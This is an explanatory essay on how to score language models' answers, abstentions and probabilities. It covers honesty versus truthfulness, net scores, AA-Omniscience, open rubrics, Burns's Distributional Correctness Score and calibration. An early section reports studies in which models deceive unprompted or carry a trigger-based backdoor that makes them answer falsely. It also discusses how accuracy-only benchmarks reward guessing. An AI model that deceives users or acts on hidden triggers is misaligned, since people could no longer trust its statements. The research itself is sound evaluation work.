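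An examiner can use a scoring rule without settling whether a language model has beliefs. A weather forecast gets the same Brier score whether it comes from a meteorologist or from a program that nobody credits with beliefs. The question is harder to avoid when the examiner wants to know whether a model is lying. Hofweber and colleagues warn that their measure relies on the model's answers, so it doesn't work for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes.

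### Truthfulness and honesty

Here, a statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes an honest statement that isn't truthful. If someone thinks the capital is Sydney but says "Canberra" to mislead a tourist, the statement is truthful but not honest.

A scoring rule can be applied to either the statement or the belief, and the two scores can be opposites. The table gives the Brier score of each for the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital, counting only the squared error on that claim.

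| Case | Believes it to degree | States it to degree | Score of the belief (lower is better) | Score of the statement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest mistake | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lie | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Lie that happens to be true | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

An examiner who sees only statements can't tell an honest mistake from a lie. The remedies differ, because a mistaken speaker needs information that a liar already has.

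Honesty can be scored separately, such as by the squared gap between a speaker's stated degree of belief and her real one. This honesty score is 0 in the first two cases and 0.81 in the last two. A proper score gives a speaker a reason to state her real degree of belief, but only if she cares more about the proper score than about what she could gain by lying.

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, applies the distinction to language models. It puts a model under pressure to say something false, asks it separately, without that pressure, what it believes is true, and compares the two answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but not dishonest. The comparison is reliable only if the second answer reflects what the model believes, and that answer is still the model's own report.

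### What models report when they deceive

Asad and colleagues asked models to rate, with each response, how likely the answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). Each rating had ten levels, recorded as 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The two ratings should be similar for a sincere speaker.

One study tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 334 items from MASK and 400 scenarios from two other collections. Some instructions were to answer correctly and others to answer falsely. Another language model read each response and its reasoning, then judged whether the response was deceptive. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

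The table shows the average commitment and belief for deceptive responses to the MASK items when the instructions asked for a false answer.

| Instruction | Qwen: commitment / belief | GPT-OSS: commitment / belief | GLM: commitment / belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a falsehood plainly | 0.35 / 0.08 | 0.29 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.09 |
| Make it seem honest | 0.44 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.09 |
| Also claim the highest certainty you can justify | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.67 / 0.05 | 0.59 / 0.11 |

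Commitment rose when the instructions called for more certainty, while belief stayed near the bottom of the scale. Under the last instruction, Qwen scored 0.70 on how firmly it could defend its answers and 0.06 on how likely they were to be true. For a false answer, the squared error is 0.49 with the first score and less than 0.01 with the second. An examiner using only the first score would conclude that the model was misinformed, but the second score would suggest that it was well informed.

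A model told to state a falsehood may report low belief in its answer simply because its instructions say the answer is false. Asad and colleagues therefore showed the model its answer again without those instructions. On MASK and one of the other collections, DeceptionBench, its belief in the answer usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

Even when a neutral instruction asked the models to answer correctly, the judging model found deception in 27 per cent of Qwen's responses to the MASK items, 22 per cent of GLM's and 8 per cent of GPT-OSS's. For Qwen and GLM, average commitment was higher than average belief only in the deceptive responses, where the difference was sometimes as small as 0.03.

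Low reported belief detected Qwen's unrequested deceptions better than low commitment did, with AUCs of 0.88 versus 0.73 on DeceptionBench and 0.86 versus 0.72 on MASK. The probability of "True" did almost as well as reported belief for Qwen on MASK, but worse in the other Qwen and GLM comparisons. Average token probability also did worse than reported belief for both models. It did better than reported belief for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses.

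These results favour asking the model directly whether an answer is true over asking how well it could defend the answer. Low belief alone doesn't show that a model is lying, because a model that guesses when it doesn't know an answer should also report low belief, and it deceives nobody if it says it is guessing. The AUCs come from comparing deceptive responses with non-deceptive ones, many of which were correct.

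Readers normally see neither number. When annotators blindly compared two deceptive responses to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78 per cent of the time. Training can widen the gap between the two numbers. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence. Under neutral instructions, its commitment to deceptive answers on MASK and DeceptionBench then rose by about 0.1, while its reported belief hardly changed.

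In another experiment, models reported high belief in false answers. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes/no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Without the trigger, the models usually answered correctly. When the message contained a woman's name, one version of Qwen reported an average belief of 0.87 in its false answers, and one version of Google's Gemma reported 0.84. For that version of Qwen, reported belief, commitment and token probability all barely distinguished false answers from true ones.

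Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods. If so, the models are misinformed but honest, and comparing their statements with their beliefs would clear them of lying. But the trigger was still in the message when the models reported their beliefs, so the training may have changed those reports along with the answers. The models also answer correctly when the name is removed, and we would hardly say that a person had a settled belief if it depended on such a detail.

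## Scoring a language model's answers, errors and abstentions

An examiner can score a language model without measuring its degrees of belief, by sorting its responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The total then depends on how heavily the examiner penalizes wrong answers compared with abstentions.

### Truthful but empty answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition, choosing each so that some people would answer it wrongly. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. Text on the web often mentions seven years of bad luck, so a model trained to imitate that text is likely to answer with the superstition.

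In TruthfulQA, an answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I don't know" and "No comment" count as truthful, and so does a true remark that doesn't answer the question. A model could get a perfect score for truth by replying "No comment" to all 817 questions, so Lin and colleagues also scored each answer for informativeness, meaning whether it reduces the uncertainty the question raises.

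The best model in the main comparison was the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with instructions that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21 per cent. Of its answers, 37 per cent were true but uninformative, and 42 per cent were false but informative. A person with internet access was truthful on 94 per cent of the questions and both truthful and informative on 87 per cent. If a true, informative answer earns 1 point, a false, informative answer loses 1 and an uninformative answer earns 0, GPT-3 averages −0.21 and the person averages 0.81.

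Changing GPT-3's instructions had a large effect on how often its answers were truthful, but not on how often they were both truthful and informative. The instructions that made it more truthful seem mostly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones. Someone who scored only truthfulness would have thought that the answers had become much more useful.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Smaller models were more truthful partly because they said less, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where every model had to choose an answer. These results are for models from 2021, but separate marks for truth and informativeness still don't let an examiner rank a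 cautious model against a bold one.

### From three grades to one number

Wei and colleagues suggested two ways of turning SimpleQA's three grades into a single number. One is the F-score, the harmonic mean of share correct and share correct when answering. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions, it is

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

A model that answers every question and gets 30 per cent right has an F-score of 0.30. So does a model that gets only 19 per cent of all questions right, if it is right on 80 per cent of those it answers.

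The F-score seems to reward caution, but Wei and colleagues point out a loophole, which they credit to Adam Kalai of OpenAI. A model always gains by guessing if it is at least 50 per cent sure. A little more algebra shows that the loophole is wider than that. Write D for 2*c* + 2*i* + *n* on all the other questions. Abstaining on one more question gives an F-score of 2*c*/(D + 1), and answering it with a probability *p* of being right gives an expected F-score of (2*c* + 2*p*)/(D + 2). The second is higher whenever

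*p* > *c*/(D + 1),

which is half the F-score the model would get by abstaining. GPT-4o had an F-score of 0.38 in 2024, so it would have gained by guessing whenever it was more than about 19 per cent sure. This corresponds to an error penalty L of only 0.24. The less a model knows, the more the F-score encourages it to guess.

The other suggestion is the net score, which is the number of right answers minus L times the number of wrong ones. It has no such loophole, because the confidence threshold depends only on L. The table shows net scores, calculated from the published grades, for four of the eight models Wei and colleagues tested. All figures are per 100 questions.

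| Model (2024) | Right | Unanswered | Wrong | F-score | Net score, L = 1 | Net score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −53.7 |

GPT-4o ranks second by F-score but last by both net scores. Claude 3 Haiku ranks last by F-score. It ranks first at L = 3 only because it answered so few questions, and it got four in five of those wrong.

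All eight models scored below zero even at L = 1, so each would have done better by never answering. But the question writers aimed for hard questions and kept one only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A negative score here therefore doesn't mean a model was usually wrong in everyday use.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as L rises. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree. A perfect model that answered every question and was marked wrong on those 3 per cent would have a net score of 0.94 at L = 1 but only 0.70 at L = 9.

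### The Omniscience Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, uses a net score for its own benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search tools. A second language model grades the answers and may also mark one as partially correct, for instance "25" when the right figure is 24.8. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* unanswered, the index is

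100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers and abstentions both score zero. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so L is 1 and the confidence threshold is 0.5, as in Goldman's three-valued measure.

The instructions don't quite match the formula. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't state the penalty. A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering. If it takes "confident" to mean 90 per cent sure, it abstains and gives up that expected gain. The index therefore partly measures how a model interprets a vague instruction.

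When the benchmark started in late 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly and about 31 per cent incorrectly. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent correctly but about 49 per cent incorrectly, and scored near −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly but scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6, because it answered only about 22 per cent incorrectly. A high score on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability didn't guarantee a high score here, and the much older Llama 3.1 405B beat several newer models.

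Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. They call this a limitation of the index, but it follows directly from the choice of L. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a source that is wrong more often than right is worse than having no source.

Scores soon rose, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 points. Its share of correct answers was 14 percentage points above the previous best. That works out to about 53 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the model led mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

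Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for the version launched in October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new question set does not explain the rise in scores since 2025, because removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores. Models also don't seem to have memorised the public questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

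Claude Fable 5.1 answers the largest share of questions correctly, 68 per cent, but comes third on the index. We can estimate from the published figures how it and Gemini 4 Carbon answered, and how the same answers would score with other penalties.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partially right or unanswered | 37 | 10 |
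| Net score, L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Net score, L = 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Net score, L = 9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 comes out ahead only if L is below about 0.54. Its scores at L = 3 and L = 9 may be unfairly low, because it was not given those penalties and might have answered less often if it had been.

### A rate that can rise without a new error

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. It is meant to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model that never answers has a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In earlier results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* page, GPT-5.5 had the highest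 share of correct answers and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index for ranking models uses share correct, weighted at 10 per cent, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5 per cent, rather than the net score. Unlike the net score, the sum of these two parts can fall when a model replaces an abstention with a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 6. Its hallucination rate is 24/30, or 80 per cent, and the two parts contribute 7 + 1 = 8 points to the index. If it then answers one of the 6 correctly, its hallucination rate rises to 24/29, or about 83 per cent, because the denominator counts only wrong answers and abstentions. The contribution falls to 7.96 points.

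### Why share correct favours guessing

Most benchmarks still report only the share of questions answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*, that this encourages guessing. Errors and abstentions both earn 0, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Careful wording of the questions doesn't change this.

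This matters even if a language model has no goal of scoring well, because developers train many versions of a model and compare them on benchmarks before choosing one. Suppose two versions can reliably answer the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The version that guesses can expect 68 right answers and 32 errors, while the version that abstains gets 60 right and makes no errors. A developer who selects by share correct will release the one that guesses. With a penalty of L = 1 for each error, the guesser's expected score is 36 and the abstainer's score is 60.

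The same thing happens with real models. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its net score at L = 1 is −51, compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

OpenAI also argues that better knowledge alone can't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Abstaining can, since a model doesn't have to answer when it is unsure. Better scoring would therefore help more with errors a model makes when it is uninformed than with those it makes when it is misinformed. If its training data has left it nearly certain that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it should still expect to gain by answering, even at L = 9. The incentive argument shows that share correct encourages guessing, but not how many of models' false statements are guesses.

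### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes its marking scheme. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose 3 and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer should give it if a wrong answer loses 1 point, but abstain if a wrong answer loses 3.

The instructions in AA-Omniscience are vague, so a model could assume the wrong penalty for errors. It has no reason to do so when the question includes the scoring rule. If that rule sets no penalty for errors, guessing is the right choice and misleads nobody.

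Examiners can add the rule to existing questions. The United Nations University article *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* compares the idea to older versions of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which took off marks for wrong answers. It lists one advantage as letting examiners compare models at several thresholds. A model that does well only at L = 1 may have a lot of knowledge but also guess a lot. To score above zero at L = 9, a model must be right on more than 90 per cent of the questions it answers.

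Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on the full SimpleQA test with four models from late 2025. Their program gives the models various instructions about abstaining and grades the answers using SimpleQA's own instructions, according to the notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*.

The experiment also included a simple consistency check, which abstains if two answers to the same question disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered the share correct from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who selected by share correct would have rejected it. But it raised the open-rubric score at L = 1 from 0.46 to 0.55.

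If Gemini 3 Pro answered in much the same way under both kinds of marking, the check withheld about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, reducing wrong answers from about 25 to about 6. This trade is worthwhile whenever L is above 10/19, or about 0.53. The check requires a second answer to every question, and it can't catch an error that the model makes consistently.

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining every time. The faulty questions in SimpleQA account for some of this, particularly at L = 9, where they could lower a score by up to about 0.3, compared with about 0.12 at L = 3. The four models seem to have answered far more often than the penalties for errors justified.

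### Announcing rewards

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more closely whether models respond to stated rewards. Their instructions asked the model how confident it was, stated the reward for each outcome, and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. Answering has the higher expected score if *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, that is, if *p* is above 0.7. These rewards are equivalent to an L of about 2.3.

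Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess. They could then see whether the model had withheld mostly wrong answers or had simply become less willing to answer.

The table shows how GPT-5 mini did on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about obscure facts. The last column gives the average reward under the announced rule, calculated from the published results.

| Instructions to GPT-5 mini | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | Average reward |
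|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| All three parts of I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| (Never answering) | 0% | none | 0.40 |

With the full instructions, GPT-5 mini withheld 64 per cent of the answers it would have got wrong and gave 81 per cent of those it would have got right. This is good evidence that it can identify, to some extent, which of its answers are doubtful. When it was told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88 per cent of its wrong answers but gave just 47 per cent of its right ones. The same short instruction made Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refuse almost every question.

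Under the announced rule, however, GPT-5 mini would have earned more by never answering. So would the other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama, which earned averages of about 0.37 and 0.21 respectively. The instructions made all three models more selective, but not as selective as the rewards warranted.

Each part of the instructions had some effect. Without the rewards, GPT-5 mini answered 76 per cent of the questions instead of 56, and 43 per cent of those answers were wrong. Without the request for its confidence, it answered only 25 per cent and withheld many right answers. Zong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 15 combinations of models and question sets, and in 14 of them the full instructions separated right from wrong answers better than rewards and confidence alone.

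An examiner may not need such elaborate instructions. Zong and colleagues also ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by the model's stated confidence and kept only the top 56 per cent. Of these, 32 per cent were wrong, slightly fewer than with the full instructions. The full instructions did better for the other two models.

The size of the penalty made little difference. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced loss for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was more than 99 per cent sure. But 42.5 per cent of its answers were still wrong, compared with 41.8 per cent before. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 had a larger effect, lowering the share of its answers that were wrong to 28.5 per cent. A right answer could earn at most 1 point, so the model should then have always abstained, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers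 it would have got right.

Zong and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found the same weak response to larger penalties. Open rubrics therefore let an examiner see whether a model adjusts to the stakes, but they don't ensure that it will. Some models may need further training, or a separate program that compares their confidence with the threshold. The experiments also covered only short factual questions, so they don't show how models would respond when a long answer contains many claims.

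### When nobody states the penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be, even when they ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Developers can set a default penalty for ordinary conversations, and results at several values of L would help them choose it. But one default can't suit both that question and a question about when a pharmacy closes. A good assistant would work out the stakes from the question. An open rubric doesn't test this ability because the stakes are already given.

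A model may also follow a stated rule well but guess freely when there is none. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini withheld almost two-thirds of its likely errors when the instructions gave it a reason to. When simply asked to answer, it attempted nearly every question and was wrong more than half the time, although it declined two-thirds of the questions on Google's test of factual recall. An examiner who wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary use should therefore also ask the questions without a rule and apply the penalty afterwards. It would be unfair to blame the model for missing a threshold it never saw, but its errors still affect its users.

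Three grades also leave out most of what a hedged answer conveys. SimpleQA grades a hedged answer the same as a confident one, whether it is right or wrong. Its instructions to the grader include a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, where "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct. If the model names Malia but says it isn't sure about the other child, the grader treats the question as unanswered.

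The scoring is this strict because, if a hedge excused every error, a model could add "I may be wrong" to every answer and never lose a point. But strict scoring also gives the model no credit for telling a reader how likely its answer is to be right. Under a net score with L = 3, the model should withhold an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right, even though that answer would help someone choosing which of two pharmacies to phone first.

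## Scoring the probabilities a language model gives

A language model computes a probability for each answer it might give, and these probabilities can express uncertainty, as its words can. On a multiple-choice question, an examiner can score all of the probabilities instead of only the top-ranked answer. If "I don't know" is one of the options, the examiner can score its probability too.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

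Burns (2025) proposes a score of this kind in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*. Burns accepts OpenAI's argument that benchmarks reward guessing, but objects that a penalty for wrong answers still ignores how a model divides its belief among the options. For example, two hypothetical models give the following probabilities on a question where C is right.

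| | A | B | C | D | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Both models rank C first, so both get full marks under any scheme that scores only the top answer. They also have the same V-value, 0.40. But Model 1 gives the wrong answers a total probability of 0.59, while Model 2 gives them only 0.21 and puts most of the rest on "I don't know".

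Burns's Distributional Correctness Score, or DCS, separates the two:

DCS = (p_correct − p_wrong) × (1 − p_IDK).

Here p_wrong is the total probability of the wrong answers, and p_IDK is the probability of "I don't know". Model 1 scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188, and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116. The score runs from −1 for certainty in wrong answers to 1 for certainty in the right one. Certainty in "I don't know" scores 0.

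If the probabilities add up to 1, then 1 − p_IDK equals p_correct + p_wrong, and the formula simplifies to

DCS = p_correct² − p_wrong².

This form makes it obvious that moving probability from a wrong answer to "I don't know" always improves the score, which is one of the results in Burns's paper. The paper does not include the form itself.

The Brier score doesn't have this property if an examiner treats "I don't know" as a fifth answer. Model 1 then gets a penalty of 0.529 and Model 2 gets 0.537, because belief in "I don't know" counts as belief in another falsehood. A net score can separate the models if each picks its answer at random according to its probabilities. With an error penalty of L = 1, their expected scores are −0.19 for Model 1 and +0.19 for Model 2.

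DCS multiplies these expected net scores by 1 − p_IDK, so abstention lowers the score twice. A model that puts all its probability on the truth for half the questions and on "I don't know" for the other half has an average DCS of 0.5. A model that divides its probability equally between the truth and "I don't know" on every question averages only 0.25. If both models picked answers at random according to these probabilities, they would be right equally often and never wrong.

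### What the score rewards

Burns lets examiners give different weights to p_correct and p_wrong. The error penalty L is the weight for wrong answers divided by the weight for right ones, and it gives the usual threshold, t = L/(1 + L). Burns's definition requires the weight for right answers to be at least as large as the weight for wrong ones, which would keep t at or below 0.5. But the paper's examples break this restriction by using a weight of 9 for wrong answers to get a threshold of 0.9.

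When a model assigns no probability to "I don't know", DCS equals 2 × p_correct − 1. This is V-value on a different scale, so it creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

Adding "I don't know" doesn't remove this incentive. Let S be the total probability that a model reports for the real answers, and let *p* be its degree of belief in the likeliest one. For any given S, the model does best to put all of it on that answer, and its expected score is then

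S² × (2*p* − 1).

The best value of S is 1 if *p* is above 0.5 and 0 if *p* is below 0.5. A model that maximised its DCS would therefore claim certainty either in one answer or in "I don't know", and would never report the intermediate probabilities that the score is meant to evaluate.

DCS is also unaffected by how belief is spread among the wrong answers. Fay, who has no idea what the capital of Australia is, and Gus, who is fairly sure it is Sydney, both give the correct answer a probability of 0.25. If neither puts any probability on "I don't know", both score −0.5. Fay could raise her score to 0 by moving all her probability to "I don't know", even though she would know no more than before.

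Burns's theoretical analysis has a related problem, because its proof assumes that the model assigns no probability to "I don't know". This leads to the conclusion that, on a question with *k* answers, the expected score of a model with no information is at most (2 − *k*)/*k*, which is −0.5 when there are four answers. But such a model can always score 0 by abstaining.

Burns deliberately made DCS an improper score. A forecaster predicts events that could go either way, but a benchmark question has a fixed answer, so Burns considers it meaningless to require a model to report how often each option is correct. DCS is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, and in particular to penalise confident error more than admitted ignorance.

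Honest probabilities still have meaning when a question has a fixed answer. Fay's 0.25 describes what she knows about Canberra, not a chance event in Australia. The Brier score doesn't require her to match a frequency for each option, and someone who is certain of the truth gets the best score. A model's users also need calibrated probabilities to decide which answers to check.

Burns wants benchmarks to adopt DCS because developers select models by their benchmark scores. Burns's defence would be stronger if the score were only used to describe models, as V-value describes Goldman's communities. If a model is 60 per cent sure of each of its answers, and is right that often, a developer who selects by DCS will prefer a version that claims certainty every time. That version will be certain of a falsehood on 40 per cent of the questions, which is what Burns wants to discourage.

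Burns is right that a proper score for probabilities doesn't determine how much an abstention is worth. An examiner can use a net score for the decision to answer and a separate, proper score for the probabilities of the real answers.

### Six small models on twelve benchmarks

Burns tested DCS on six models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The largest had about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 existing multiple-choice benchmarks and computed the probability each model gave each option. The table shows averages over the 12 benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

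| Model | Share correct | Net score, L = 1 | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen3 8B | 44.4 | 10.2 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 16.4 | −7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 11.0 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.2 | 6.8 | −15.8 |
| Llama TFree HAT 7B | 27.9 | 7.0 | −11.6 |
| DialoGPT-Medium | 17.5 | −14.8 | −21.6 |

The DeepSeek model ranked first by share correct but fifth by DCS. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative DCS. The best DCS was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where the model's share correct was 0.678.

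The difference between 0.678 and 0.19 partly reflects the different scales of the two scores. Llama's net score on the same questions was 0.356, so about two-thirds of the drop comes from subtracting wrong answers and the rest from using all the probabilities.

Whether DCS is positive also depends partly on the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all the options, including "I don't know", scores 0 when there are two real answers, −0.32 when there are four and −0.66 when there are ten. Four of the benchmarks have two real answers, and only one of their 24 scores was negative (−0.001). Every model scored below zero on six benchmarks, five of which have four or more answers.

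A negative score therefore doesn't show that a model was confident of anything false. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B ranked "I don't know" first on about 63 per cent of the questions, and its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. Its DCS was still −0.34, about what it would get by spreading probability evenly over four answers and "I don't know". Small probabilities spread over several wrong answers could produce scores like this just as well as confidence in wrong answers, which is how Burns explains them.

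In six cases, a model's share correct and net score were both exactly 0 on a whole benchmark. The model never ranked a right or wrong answer first, so it must have ranked "I don't know" first on every question. Burns suggests instead that these models failed to understand the instructions.

This may have little to do with the models' knowledge. The phrase "I do not know" appeared in the instructions and again among the options, and a model may assign a higher probability to a common phrase that is already in its prompt than to "Use a pinch of salt". Burns kept the options similar in length and adjusted for the remaining differences, but that doesn't correct for how common a phrase is.

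The test also provides little evidence about current leading models, which are far more capable. The conditions were unusual even for the DeepSeek model, because its developers trained it to reason before answering, but Burns scored the options directly after the question. As in AA-Omniscience, the instructions stated that mistakes "may be penalised" but not by how much.

Obtaining the probabilities in another way could give different scores. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares two ways of getting a model to predict how a group of people would answer a survey question. The probabilities of the option letters reflected the model's own behaviour but were too concentrated on a few answers. The percentages the model wrote out for each option captured the shape of the group's opinion better but didn't always match the model's behaviour. These questions were about opinions, but an examiner using DCS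 on factual questions has to choose between the same two methods.

*Inside-Out* (2025) uses only the order of the probabilities, or other scores, that a model gives to answers. It measures whether correct answers rank above plausible wrong ones. This can reveal knowledge that a single answer doesn't show, because a model sometimes produces a wrong answer even though it scores a right one higher. But a ranking doesn't distinguish a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 from one that gives it 0.26 and each of three wrong answers slightly less.

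### How well calibrated are language models?

Measuring calibration requires only one probability per question, the model's confidence in the answer it gave. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) examined three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found that the models' probabilities poorly matched their chances of being right. The researchers then tried to improve the match, for example by training the models further or adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

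*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an attempt to train models to predict whether they could answer a question before answering it. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question to see how often the model was right. In one version, they added a small component that output the probability directly. In the other, the model stated its confidence in words, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, but this didn't bring the benefits they had hoped for on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

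A model may not need insight into itself to predict whether it will answer correctly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict which questions each of them would get right. When they couldn't see the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's successes, and also at predicting Llama's. If Qwen had private access to its own confidence, it should have predicted its own successes better than Llama did. A separate predictor had a calibration error of at most 0.02 on MMLU, so a well-calibrated confidence estimate for one model's answer can come from a different model.

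Calibration is much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for the test. It asks each model how confident it is and reports a calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The leaderboard ranks models by the share they answer correctly, although Scale AI emphasises that calibration matters too.

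The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026. The last column of the table, added here, shows the error a model would have had if it had always claimed certainty. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Share correct | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 |
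| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94.3 |

Gemini answered the most questions correctly, but its calibration error was almost as large as if it had always claimed to be certain. This was less true of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro. A model's Brier score can't be lower than the square of its calibration error, so Kimi K2.5's Brier score was at least 0.45. It would have been 0.18 if Kimi had stated 24 per cent confidence in every answer.

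These figures don't cover the strongest current models. By August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5 per cent correct and Claude Opus 5 54.9 per cent. When a model always claims certainty, answering more questions correctly lowers its calibration error, even if it gets no better at recognising its own mistakes.

The test's difficulty also affects the result. A model that gets 5 per cent of the answers right can be underconfident by at most 5 points but overconfident by up to 95. Errors in the answer key also make a model look misinformed when it confidently gives the right answer. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30 per cent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated this finding.

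### Training with the Brier score

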